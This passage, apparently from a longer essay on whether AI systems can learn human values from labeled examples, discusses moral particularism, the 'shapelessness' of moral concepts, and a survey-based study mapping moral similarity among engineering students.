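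The argument also applies only to what unlabeled inputs add. *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that a teacher who provides information about the labels of given inputs should help whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. Even a tired rater provides such information, so a student can still average out the rater's random mistakes in judging offensiveness.

### Whether moral concepts have a pattern

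Some philosophers doubt that all the things a moral word applies to share a feature that can be described without moral words. The doubt goes back to a 1981 article by John McDowell. Most philosophers accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, a principle called *supervenience*. McDowell observed that cruel acts might still share no descriptive feature that sets them apart, an idea philosophers call *shapelessness*. Someone with no idea of cruelty could then study a long list of cruel acts, described in neutral terms, and be unable to say whether a new act belongs on it.

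Supervenience guarantees that a complete list of descriptions exists, at least in principle. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains, philosophers on both sides agree that such a list wouldn't count as a moral principle. It would be enormous and full of irrelevant detail, and it wouldn't explain why the acts are wrong.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argue that there must be a pattern in the cases a moral word applies to, because people learn moral concepts. A child sees a limited number of examples and then applies the word to new cases mostly as other people do, which would be incredible if the examples had nothing in common. The pattern may be complicated, and it may take the form "this feature or that one or a third".

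*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) offers several other explanations of how people learn such concepts. They may compare new cases with typical examples. They seem to do this with birds, since they recognize a robin as a bird faster than a penguin. They may learn rules of thumb with exceptions, such as "birds fly". Or they may learn to see things as their community does. Tsu describes a grown man who puts on colorful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognize this as devotion to one's parents, while an outsider could watch many such performances and notice everything they had in common without understanding why they count as devotion.

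Tsu also asks what makes two things similar. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals with different structures, yet people consistently call both jade. Whether they share a pattern depends on which similarities count.

That question matters more to a student than whether a pattern exists, because expansion requires neighboring cases to share a label. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give an example where they don't. Breaking a promise seems wrong. It seems right once we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again once we learn that it cost many more lives. The three descriptions overlap heavily, but the verdict changes with each added fact. A student that treated them as neighbors and gave them the same label would get at least one wrong, even if the verdicts follow a definite pattern.

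McDowell's doubt is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because a language model learns from text full of moral words and people's reactions. It can group cruel acts together because people respond to them alike, whether or not the acts share a neutral description. A probe that detects cruelty therefore wouldn't refute McDowell. Väyrynen adds in *Shapelessness in Context* that if moral words are shapeless, many other words are too. Words for mental states, such as "pain", may be examples. Shapelessness would then be no special reason to expect a student to fail at values.

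### Moral similarity on a map

Experiments can test whether people agree about which moral cases are alike. Colors can be arranged in a space where similar shades lie close together, and the shades of blue form a region. Peterson proposed in 2017 that moral principles form regions in the same way. Critics objected that one person might compare cases by their consequences and another by their fairness, so the average of their answers would be meaningless.

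In a test of this proposal, 475 engineering students at Texas A&M University completed a survey about ten cases, two for each of five principles: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. The two cases for a principle had little in common on the surface. Those for autonomy, for example, were about internet censorship in China and fracking in the United States. The students rated the moral similarity of all 45 pairs from 1 to 7 and chose the principle that best fitted each case. After excluding careless answers, the researchers used the average ratings of the remaining 392 students to place the cases as points, with less similar cases farther apart.

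In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle lay close together, even for students who rated similarity before they saw the list of principles. In two dimensions, the cases for autonomy and fairness overlapped.

The shared structure appears only in averages. Two students' ratings correlated at 0.29 on average in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other, yet the averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.99. These figures are consistent, because averaging 219 people whose ratings correlate at 0.23 gives a reliability of about 0.98. With random groups of 20 students, the map failed at least one statistical test 30% to 50% of the time, so a small panel of specialists might not reveal such a structure. All the students were taking the same ethics course, so a more varied group might agree less.

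When the researchers kept only one case per principle, most of the maps were no better than chance. The data therefore show which cases are close neighbors, but little about how the principles relate to one another. Expansion depends on close neighbors, so it is encouraging that people recognized them even when the cases differed greatly in subject.

But these regions group cases by the principle that applies, not by the verdict. Fairness applies both to a company that pays men and women equally and to one that secretly pays women less, so the two cases could be neighbors with opposite labels. A student that gave neighbors the same answer would then be wrong about one of them.
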